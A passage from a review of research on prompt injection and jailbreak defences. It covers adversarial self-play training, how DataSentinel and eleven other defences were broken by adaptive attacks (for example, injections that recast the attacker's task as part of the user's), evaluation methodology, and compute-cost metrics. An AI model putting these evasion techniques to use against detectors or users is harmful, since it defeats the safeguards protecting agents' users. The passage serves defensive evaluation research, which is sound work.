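|---|---|
| Task completed, attack failed | 1 |
| Task not completed, attack failed | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeded, whether or not the task was completed | −1 |

This game isn't zero-sum either, because when an attack fails, the defender's payoff depends on whether the user's task was done, but the attacker's doesn't. The payoffs make it worthwhile to take quite large risks. Suppose an agent is sure to finish a task unless an attack succeeds, which happens with probability q. Its average payoff is 1 − 2q if it carries on and −0.2 if it gives up, so it should carry on unless q exceeds 60%. A bank would probably want a much larger penalty for a successful attack.

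Training has three stages. First, the attacker learns from successful attacks written by two stronger models. Attacker and defender then train together, each facing a mixture of the opponent's current version and saved earlier versions. This mixture is meant to stop the defender from forgetting old attacks, as the spam filters did when spammers dropped a word and later went back to it. In the last stage, the saved attackers attack two stronger agents, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zhang and colleagues keep the runs in which these agents finish the task safely, and train the defender to imitate those runs.

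A small Qwen agent was tested on 1,187 cases against an attacker that adapts during each task. The attack success rate was 41.3% before training, 25.8% after the game and 0.2% after the imitation stage. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.6% to 54.8% and then 76.2%. A defender trained only against fixed injections had an attack success rate of 31.0%, about five points higher than the defender trained through the game.

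The game's larger contribution was indirect. It gave the imitation stage a better defender to start from, and attackers that drew more useful demonstrations out of the teachers. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by training four defenders on equal amounts of demonstration data:

| Starting point | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under game-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
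| Untrained agent | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Agent after the game | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Imitation without any game had already cut the attack success rate to 15.0%. The teachers were also hard to attack, and only 0.4% of the same attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

The 0.25% figure is for one attempt by one attacker. When four saved attackers had two attempts each, at least one succeeded in 5.0% of cases. Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished defender and trained an attacker specifically against it, but that attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%. However, it started from one of their saved attackers and shared the defender's base model. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 writes the attacks, the success rate was 37.4% before training, 15.8% after the game and 14.1% after imitation. Imitation, the last stage, removed nearly all the remaining successes by related attackers but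 only about a tenth of those by GPT-5.4.

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that helped harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection. The paper reports that robustness improves as developers scale up the attacker's search, the computation for self-play and the range of training environments together. It also says that the attacker had less training on images, multi-message attacks and jailbreaks, so there is less reason to expect a benefit in those cases.

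### An equilibrium among nearby prompts

Han and Zhu, in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, defend a model without changing its weights. The defender in their Stackelberg game, the Purple Agent, tries to anticipate the attacker's next prompt by simulating variations on the conversation so far. It stores every prompt that produced a jailbreak, whether in simulation or in the real conversation, and blocks any new prompt that is very close in meaning to a stored one.

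Since the full equilibrium is out of reach, Han and Zhu settle for a local condition. Let v be 1 if the current prompt achieves a jailbreak and 0 if it does not, and let v̄ be the average success of nearby prompts. For a prompt that has failed, they call the position a local ε-equilibrium if

v̄ ≤ v + ε.

The condition is weak because it averages over nearby prompts. If one nearby prompt in a hundred works, v̄ is 0.01, and the condition holds with an ε of only 0.01. But an attacker who finds that prompt succeeds every time they use it. An ordinary equilibrium requires that no player can gain by deviating, so the condition would have to use the best nearby prompt instead of the average. It still wouldn't cover prompts further away, such as the same request in another language.

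In the tests on DeepSeek-V3, an attacker with 200 rounds averaged 79.0 jailbreaks without the Purple Agent and 39.4 with it. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that ordinary users would hardly notice the defence, but they didn't test it on harmless prompts.

### How DataSentinel failed

The history of DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, shows most clearly what game training can and can't guarantee in a defence. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), a different group from Self-RedTeam's, built it on an existing trick. The system tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, the model has probably followed instructions in the text instead, and the system flags the text. A good detector of this kind has to follow injected instructions easily, so they trained theirs to be more vulnerable to prompt injection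 than an ordinary model.

They set this up as a minimax problem. Let g be the detector, f the model that does the user's work, and x a text containing an injection. The loss ℓ is small when a model's output matches the desired one. In simplified form, the problem is to

minimise over g: max over x of [−ℓ(key, g(x)) − αℓ(attacker's output, f(x))] + βℓ(key, g(clean text)).

The attacker chooses x so that the detector still repeats the key while the working model does what the attacker wants. The detector learns not to repeat the key when it reads such a text, and to repeat it when the text is clean. The weights α and β balance these aims.

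Solving the inner maximum properly would mean optimising a whole text for every pair of a user's task and an attacker's task. Liu and colleagues left the user's data and the injected instruction unchanged and optimised only a short string between them, using the same string for all pairs. For three rounds, they alternated between improving this string and retraining the detector. This took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost roughly 90 cents.

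The detector's false positive rate was close to zero, and it missed at most 7% of the injections from nine existing attacks. Liu and colleagues also tried three attacks designed around the detector, including one that could rewrite the entire text. The detector missed at most 6% of these, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Then it missed 87%. In that case the attacker can get the wrong answer by altering the data, as a spammer does, without injecting an instruction. Liu and colleagues reported this as a known hard problem outside the detector's main purpose.

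Nasr and colleagues later attacked DataSentinel with a language model they trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. They used two tasks from the original tests, judging sentiment and detecting spam, and tried to make the working model do one when the user had asked for the other. Their attack evaded the detector in every case. The working model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. In the original tests, the detector had missed only 1% of the strongest attacks when the user wanted spam detected and the attacker wanted sentiment judged.

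The successful injections redefined the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it. They presented the attacker's task as the proper way to do the work, so the two sets of instructions did not openly conflict. The detector had learned to react to texts with a rival instruction after a separating string, and these injections did not fit that pattern.

This doesn't show that minimax reasoning is wrong. A minimax strategy limits the defender's loss over the attacks in the maximum, and DataSentinel's training took the maximum over a small set. Suppose a developer has two detectors with these miss rates:

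| | Separator attacks | Redefined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 1% | 100% |
| **Detector B** | 20% | 20% |

If she considers only separator attacks, the minimax choice is A, with a worst case of 1%. If she considers both kinds, it is B, with a worst case of 20%. The reasoning is sound each time, but the first calculation leaves out redefined tasks. Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson from image classifiers, where optimising attacks inside the training loop has given real robustness, but only to the kinds of attack used in the loop.

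The search may also have missed the strongest string because it ran for only three short rounds, so the true worst case could be higher even among separator attacks.

Enlarging the set would help, but it may cause more false positives. Liu and colleagues note that their detector could already flag harmless instructions that users put in their own data. A detector that also reacted to any text explaining how to do a task would presumably flag many more.

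### What "equilibrium" can mean for two neural networks

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain from any change to its own strategy, but training tries only small changes to a network's weights. Suppose an attacker model has learned to hide requests in role-play, and every slight variation on its prompts works less well. The model will keep using role-play, even if a cipher would succeed every time, because no series of small improvements leads from role-play to ciphers. Both players' rewards will level off, just as they would at an equilibrium.

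The rewards may also never level off. Two players who keep adjusting to each other can cycle through the same strategies, as the spam filter and spammer did. Saved opponents and running averages make this less likely, but neither guarantees that a pair of neural networks will converge.

Paulus and colleagues do prove that AdvGame has a unique Nash equilibrium, on the assumption that each model can set the probability of every possible output separately. Real networks can't, since changing a weight to affect one output changes many others. Even the exact equilibrium would not cover every attack. AdvGame penalises each model for drifting from its starting point, so the equilibrium attacker writes prompt x with a probability proportional to

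(probability that the starting model writes x) × exp(average reward from x / β).

This is quantal response again, with λ = 1/β, except that each prompt is also weighted by how likely the starting model was to write it. AdvGame sets β to 0.1. If a successful attack earns 1 more than a failed one, success multiplies a prompt's odds relative to a failed one by e^10, or about 22,000. That is a large boost for a readable prompt, but if the starting model would write a certain gibberish suffix once in 10^50 attempts, the equilibrium attacker will practically never use it, even if it always works. The defender can therefore be in equilibrium with this attacker and still have no defence against GCG.

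A developer can still find a lower limit on how far a trained defender is from equilibrium. She freezes the defender, trains new attackers against it, and measures how much better they do than the attacker from the original training. CoER's defender looked very close to equilibrium by this measure, but the new attacker came from the same family as the old ones.

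## Running an adaptive evaluation of a language model defence

An attacker from the same family as the training attackers is a lenient test of a defence. Image classifier researchers learned a similar lesson twice. As Ma and colleagues recount, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many defences with high scores against fixed attacks failed once someone adapted the attack to them. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though their developers had already run adaptive attacks. For language models, many developers went back to testing with fixed lists of known prompts or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues showed how much those tests had missed. Other groups have since built stronger automated attackers, and a few defences have held up fairly well.

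### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences from four classes. Prompting defences add wording that redirects the model to its task. Trained defences are models trained on examples of attacks. Filters are separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs or outputs. The last class relies on something the attacker is not supposed to know, such as DataSentinel's key.

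For each defence, they picked whichever of these attacks seemed most likely to work:

- They used a gradient attack, GCG, only on RPO.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model sees how the defended system responds, gets five tries per session, and learns from the tries that score best.
- The search attack keeps a varied pool of earlier injections and has a language model rewrite some of them, for up to 800 queries.
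- More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks. Those on the four filters are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Class | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
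| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret | DataSentinel | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
| Secret | MELON | Search | 95% |

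Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, and Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for the first two prompting defences with those attacks. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The successful injections overcame this by presenting the attacker's task as something the agent had to do first to serve the user. Many of the injections that passed the filters looked like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

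MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the tool output probably caused it, so MELON flags it. Nasr and colleagues tested this on a Llama model on which attacks succeeded in every scenario when it had no defence. With no information about how MELON works, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases. Given the paper and the code, it soon found injections that take effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore accounted for 19 of the 24 percentage points by which MELON had reduced the success rate.

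A static test measures the defender's payoff against an attacker who has not yet moved. The lenient filter in the two-by-two game scored a perfect 0 on such a test. Likewise, AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against a real model, GPT-5 Mini, with any of seven defences or with none, so the static test could not distinguish a useful defence from a useless one. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 75% with PromptGuard and 47% with Spotlighting.

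These results can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept to each developer's own test. The attacker only had to make StruQ's model print a certain phrase, but had to get PIGuard's agent to carry out an action. Their attackers also had ample computing power, so the results are little guide to the risk from someone with only a few hours and no attack program. The researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

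The choice of defences also affects the result. "The Attacker Moves Second" left out CaMeL and other systems that fix a plan before reading untrusted text, because attacks on most of the chosen tasks would have been certain to fail. The twelve defences it broke all depend on a model to resist or recognise an attack.

### Write the threat model

An adaptive evaluation starts with a threat model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed one, written with several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute for a public competition. The attacker controls one piece of text, such as an email. He sees the whole conversation leading up to it and knows exactly which action he wants from the agent. In most scenarios, the attack succeeds only if the agent's reply also gives the user no sign of it. Few real attackers know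 this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though a more skilful attacker with the same information could still exceed them.

Evaluators often choose goals carelessly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines ten requests about political activities that Chu and colleagues had listed as violations of AI companies' rules. Under OpenAI's policy, one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported that a jailbreak succeeded with over 80% of such requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An evaluator can detect this problem by sending the requests without an attack. In some of Chu and colleagues' categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of the unaltered requests, so either those models were very unsafe or many of the requests were not really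 forbidden.

The threat model should also fix the number of attempts. Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that varies a model's sampling settings, had a reported success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that these rates are not comparable, because Generation Exploitation had 392 tries at each request and GCG had one.

The attacker's goal need not be harmful. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used random actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user wanted to book a tutor. A model that mistakes an injected instruction for a legitimate one may still refuse it if it is obviously harmful, and they wanted to measure susceptibility to injection separately from such refusals. The result shows how readily a model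 follows injected instructions, but not how much damage an attacker could do.

### Fix the benign workload

Next, the evaluator chooses the ordinary tasks that the system should still be able to complete, and runs them without the defence or an attack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that Gemma 3, a small open model, resisted injections better than a Qwen model of the same size but completed fewer ordinary tasks. It may have failed to follow the attacker's instructions for the same reason that it failed to follow the user's. If both the attack success rate and the completion rate are low, the evaluator should suspect that the model is not capable enough to carry out the attack before she credits the defence.

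AgentDojo gives the agent the attacker's goal as though the user had asked for it, to check whether the agent can achieve it. If the agent can't, a failed injection is no evidence of robustness.

The workload can also favour the defence. A system that plans everything in advance can handle a request that spells out each step, but it struggles when a user asks it to work through a to-do list, because the plan depends on the list's contents. If such a defence seems to stop every attack and lose no tasks, the workload probably contains few requests like the to-do list. The evaluator should include both kinds of request and use the same tasks for every defence and setting.

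### Choose several attack families

Hofer and colleagues compared two well-known attacks, a tree search called TAP and a gradient attack called GCG, on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Against the Qwen model, TAP succeeded 45% of the time and GCG 24%. In a smaller test, choosing replacement words at random worked about as well as following the gradient. Because GPT-5's weights are not public, they could only test GCG on it by reusing attacks produced on other models, which succeeded less than 1% of the time. That result alone would have made GPT-5 look almost immune, but TAP succeeded in about 5% of attempts and, over repeated runs, at least once in 30% of the combinations.

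A common mistake is to run one published attack program on its default settings and conclude from its failure that the defence works. Comparing the attack with plain repeated requests can show whether it is a strong enough test. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that was judged a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88% on the same model, and most were below 60%. The two groups used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, an attack that can't clearly beat plain repetition is a weak test of a defence.

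Old attacks are useful as a quick first screen if they have worked against robust models. Dziemian and colleagues collected successful injections from their competition and tried them on other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A defence that fails such a screen needs no further testing, but one that passes still needs to be tested with adaptive attacks.

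### Let each attack adapt

An attack is adaptive when it runs against the complete defended system and bases each new attempt on the result of the last, so optimising a prompt on the model without its defence and replaying it later does not qualify.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 copies of a language model attack together in eight teams of two. Each copy could test 20 injections, read a ranking of the best ones so far, and post notes for the others. The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt. The first three result columns count only the first 150 queries, and the last counts all 320.

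| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon | Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

An evaluator using either of the weaker attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. Hofer and colleagues saw a similar effect when they looked for a single injection that worked across many tasks. The success rate on the Qwen model was 10.7% when GPT-5 mini wrote the injections and 45.2% when GPT-5 did.

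Even 66% is probably too favourable to the Argon model itself, because the attackers were still finding new successes between query 150 and query 320. When a success rate is still rising as the query budget runs out, the result depends on the budget as much as on the defence. However, Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences that Google places around the model, so a customer's system might resist more attacks.

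An attacker should also be able to reuse what it has learned. In one test, the Argon attackers began with no stored strategies. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted them in 35% of scenarios when they saved nothing between scenarios, but in only 5% when they could save each success and build on it later.

The attacking model sometimes refuses to attack. In Hofer and colleagues' first runs with GPT-5 mini, 37% of the searches that found no working injection ended with an empty injection. A few attackers wrote injections warning the target not to trust them. The totals don't distinguish these refusals from robustness, so someone has to read a sample of the failed attempts. Rewriting the attacker's instructions cut the empty injections to 2%. Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem in their reinforcement learning attack by using a model without safety training.

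### Add human testers

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to 500 tried each scenario and the search ran once on each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

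By contrast, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), reports that their program found 47 confirmed faults in an open OpenAI model, while human experts given the same number of queries found 12. That study counted distinct faults across six categories, from leaked data to misuse of tools, whereas Nasr and colleagues asked whether anyone could reach a particular goal. Programs may be better at finding many different faults and people at achieving one particular goal, but two studies of different models aren't enough to establish this.

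Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing may be close to saturation, since less than 1% of the attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' competition platform succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people wrote those attacks for other models, so this is a static test. It doesn't measure how well the same people would do if they could develop attacks against the new models.

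In a competition, the share of attempts that succeed is the number most likely to mislead, because beginners and repeated failures lower it without making the model safer. Dziemian and colleagues received about 272,000 attempts from 464 people on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but people still broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios.

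In Nasr and colleagues' competition, adding Spotlighting to Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to raise the attackers' success rate from 28.8% to 43.7%. The increase more likely came from different people making the attempts, or from attackers learning from earlier attempts, than from the defence helping them. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, which at least kept participants from all choosing the same famous model.

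Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. The researchers recommend telling testers everything about the defence and advise developers to spend some time attacking their own defences by hand.

### Check the judge by hand

If the attacker wants an action, software can check whether the email went out or the money moved. There is no such check for most jailbreaks, so evaluators usually have a language model judge the answers. Suppose the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes. The reported rate is then, on average,

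tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems. Attacks on each succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80% of the answers from each correctly. For the first system, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks (t) and 30% of failed ones (f) as successes, so the reported rate is 60%. For the second, t is 76% and f is 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

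The error is worst when real successes are rare. Hofer and colleagues used a software check to measure their results and a judge, GPT-5 mini, to guide the search, so they could compare the two. The judge missed no real successes, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported on the Qwen model were real, and only 29.4% of those on GPT-5. Its overall accuracy on GPT-5 was 85.9%. Together, these figures imply that the judge would have reported a success rate of about 20% on GPT-5 when the true rate was about 6%.

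An evaluator who has estimated t and f by hand can correct for them:

α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f).

For GPT-5, t is 1 and f is about 0.15, so the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.15)/0.85, or about 6%. She has to estimate t and f separately for each defence and each attack, and to label some of the answers that the judge marked as failures as well as those it marked as successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger check, in which people labelled 6,642 answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. This understates their accuracy across all answers, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most plain refusals, and those are easy to judge. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the flagged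 answers were harmful. The share is 22% based on its counts but 78% based on its percentages.

Its warning about repeated attempts doesn't depend on those figures. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any answer as harmful. Over that many attempts, the judge will probably flag a harmless answer by mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before correction and the lowest afterwards. An evaluator should be suspicious when the reported success rate keeps rising but people don't find the answers more harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges helped little because they sometimes all gave the same wrong verdict.

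An attacker that learns from a score can find ways to raise the score without defeating the defence. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacker model got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, although this was not evidence of how well the defence worked. The researchers checked every apparently successful attack by hand before counting it.

### Report false positives

A defence's success against attacks means little unless we also know how many harmless inputs it blocks at the same setting. Developers sometimes use a strict threshold for the attack test and a looser one for the test on harmless text. A sign of this is that both results are good but the evaluation doesn't state that they come from the same configuration.

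For an agent, the evaluator should report how many tasks it completes as well as the filter's false positive rate, because even a low rate can affect many tasks. Suppose each task requires the agent to read ten harmless pieces of text, and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of such pieces. If the errors are independent, the agent loses at least one piece in 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of its tasks.

Nasr and colleagues found losses of about that size. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 58% with MELON, and 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the four filters, but it also prevented almost half of the ordinary tasks that the agent completed without a defence. The researchers doubt that the filters would keep even their modest robustness if tuned to a false positive rate that users would accept. Spotlighting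 and Prompt Sandwiching barely reduced task completion on this model, but they gave almost no protection.

### Defences that held up better

The attack success rate against PIGuard also depends heavily on the attacker and the model. Ma and colleagues' attacker had six rounds and saw only how often it succeeded. It raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues' 71% came from an attacker that could make up to 800 queries and also see the filter's confidence in each verdict.

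Defences that restrict what an agent may do were much harder to defeat. Progent limits the tools an agent can call to those the user's request seems to need. On GPT-4o mini, Ma and colleagues' attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace the detail back to the user. With either defence, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time on every type of task, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by at most 7 percentage points. Four of ROPE's five developers also worked on this evaluation, so an independent test would be useful.

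Six rounds is a small number, and rewording an injection is not the best way to attack a restriction. An attacker who knew the design would look for its weakest part, which in Progent is probably the language model that updates the list of permitted actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Progent's developers attacked this model themselves and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. In systems that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, the weak part is the policy, which let planted false data through.

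## Reporting robustness as the attacker's cost

Suppose one model complies with a harmful request immediately, and another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If an evaluator allows ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show what a single success rate leaves out. An attacker who weighs gain against cost, like the spammer in the 2004 game, would much prefer the first model.

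Counting attempts only partly solves the problem, because some attempts take more work than others. An attempt can mean sending a single prompt in one attack, and testing more than a hundred prompts and keeping the best in another. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's effort in computation. The idea comes from computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the effort needed to break it.

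### The risk-compute curve

Their unit is the TFLOP, a trillion arithmetic operations. Passing L tokens through a model with N weights takes about

2 × N × L

operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A model with 7 billion weights (7B) therefore needs about 3.5 TFLOPs to write an answer of 250 tokens. The cost of an attempt depends on the attack:

- **Templates.** The attack puts the request into one of eight stock disguises, chosen at random. An attempt costs one answer from the target model and one verdict from the judge.
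- **PAIR.** An attempt costs the same, plus the computation of the model that rewrites the prompt.
- **GCG.** Each step tests 128 versions of a suffix and calculates a gradient, which counts as three more passes. With 100 tokens of text, that comes to 131 × 1.4, or about 183 TFLOPs, on a 7B model. This is roughly fifty times the cost of one answer.

To draw a risk-compute curve, the evaluator runs many trials and stops each at its first success. For every limit on the number of attempts, she then calculates the share of trials that have succeeded and the average computation per trial. The average computation goes on the horizontal axis, where Biggio and colleagues' security evaluation curves had the strength of the attack.

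Suppose each attempt uses 10 TFLOPs and the evaluator allows up to four attempts per trial. Of five trials, one succeeds on the first attempt, two on the second, one on the fourth, and one never succeeds. With a limit of two attempts, the trial that succeeds on the first attempt uses 10 TFLOPs and the other four use 20 each, so the average is 90/5, or 18 TFLOPs.

| Limit on attempts | Success rate | Average computation per trial | Computation per success |
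|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 60% | 18 | 30 |
| 3 | 60% | 22 | 37 |
| 4 | 80% | 26 | 32.5 |

The middle two columns give the points of the curve. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise a curve with two numbers. One is the average computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%, here 18 TFLOPs. They record this number as infinite if the rate never reaches 50%.

The other is average efficiency, the area under the curve divided by the largest average computation. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 8 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.7 = 8.4, and 8.4/26 is about 0.32. This ratio has no units, but the paper reports its results in risk per TFLOP, so they must involve a further division that the formula omits. The results can still be used to compare models.

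The last column of the table is an addition to the paper's method, and it is closer to what a rational attacker wants to know. If he has many requests and doesn't mind which ones succeed, he should give up on each after two attempts and move on to the next. If a success is worth less to him than 30 TFLOPs of computation, he shouldn't start. An attacker with a single request that he badly wants answered will keep going, so the success rate at the highest limit matters more to him.

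### Results on ten small models

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights. They used the 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, allowed at most ten attempts at each, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. An 8B Llama model judged the answers. Each cell in this table gives the computation needed to reach 50% success, in TFLOPs, followed by the success rate within ten attempts. "Never" means the attack didn't reach 50%.

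| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3, 4B | Never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4B, safety-trained | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |
| Tulu 3, 8B, base model | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after stage 1 | Never (31%) | Never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
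| Tulu 3, after stage 2 | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, after stage 3 | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

All three attacks reached a 100% success rate against the base version of Tulu 3, so a table of success rates would not distinguish them. But GCG needed more than six times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%.

GCG needed twenty times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while the template attack needed not quite three times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of computation and hardly at all against those that need little. The ratios exaggerate this contrast because they include the judge's computation, which doesn't depend on the size of the target. The 0.5B model would need only 3.2 TFLOPs to write ten answers of 320 tokens, so the judge must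 account for most of the 8 TFLOPs in the table. Writing each answer takes fourteen times as much computation on the largest model, so an attacker who read the answers himself would see a much steeper rise for the template attack, though from a very low starting point.

(The judge's share is itself uncertain. The paper gives the judge's input as about 2,000 tokens, which would cost 32 TFLOPs per verdict, more than several of the totals in the table.)

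The template attack still succeeded 94% of the time on the largest Qwen2.5 model and used far less compute than GCG, so the practical conclusion holds. However, most of the twentyfold rise in GCG's compute comes from running a larger model, not from the model being more resistant.

Safety training cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75%, barely changed the template attack's, and raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute these mixed results to the model having trained on attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's strings do not resemble. Against PAIR, the original model was more robust at low budgets, and the safety-trained model was more robust at higher ones.

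The safety training also protected some subjects better than others. With the template attack, getting the safety-trained model to help with harassment took about five times as much computation as getting it to help with cybercrime. For cybercrime, the attack gained more per TFLOP after the safety training than before it. Someone who wants help with hacking needs the amount of computation measured for that category, whatever the average across categories is.

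Tulu 3 was most robust after the first stage of its training, in which it learned to imitate example answers. The second stage trained it on comparisons between answers, and the last used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. After each of these later stages, the template attack succeeded more often and needed fewer resources. Developers normally release the last version, which may have lost a defence that worked earlier in training.

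These are small open models, so the method matters more than the measured levels of robustness. The attacks were also mild. GCG evaluated at most 1,280 candidates for each suffix instead of its usual 256,000, so "never" means only that ten short steps weren't enough. None of the attacks adapted to a particular defence, and Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks would probably lower the measured robustness. The rankings were nearly the same on a second set of requests, JailbreakBench.

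### Whether a higher price is security

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender doesn't need perfect robustness if she can make attacks expensive enough that realistic attackers give up. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left cost out because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break.

They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in encryption. But they don't count a defence as having "true complexity-theoretic security" if "a cluster of GPUs running for 24 hours" can overcome it. This is a narrower claim than calling the defence useless.

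In encryption, each extra bit in a key doubles the codebreaker's work but hardly slows down the person who has the key. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key. Nothing in Ehghaghi and colleagues' results grows like that. A larger model increases the computation needed for each attack attempt and each honest request by the same factor.

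The cost is also too small to deter anyone who wants the answer. Running GCG on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per request. If the card rents for a dollar an hour, each request costs at most 5 cents.

An attacker's expenses can also differ from the cost of the computation. Someone attacking a model through its provider pays the provider's price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt with a 500-token prompt and a 300-token answer costs 1.6 cents, and a thousand attempts cost $16. The attacker's time and the accounts he loses to bans could easily be worth more than that. In a prompt injection, whoever runs the agent pays for its computation, and the attacker pays only for his own preparation.

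The cost-based view correctly describes how attackers decide, but computation is only part of their cost. This view is harder to apply to attacks that people can share.

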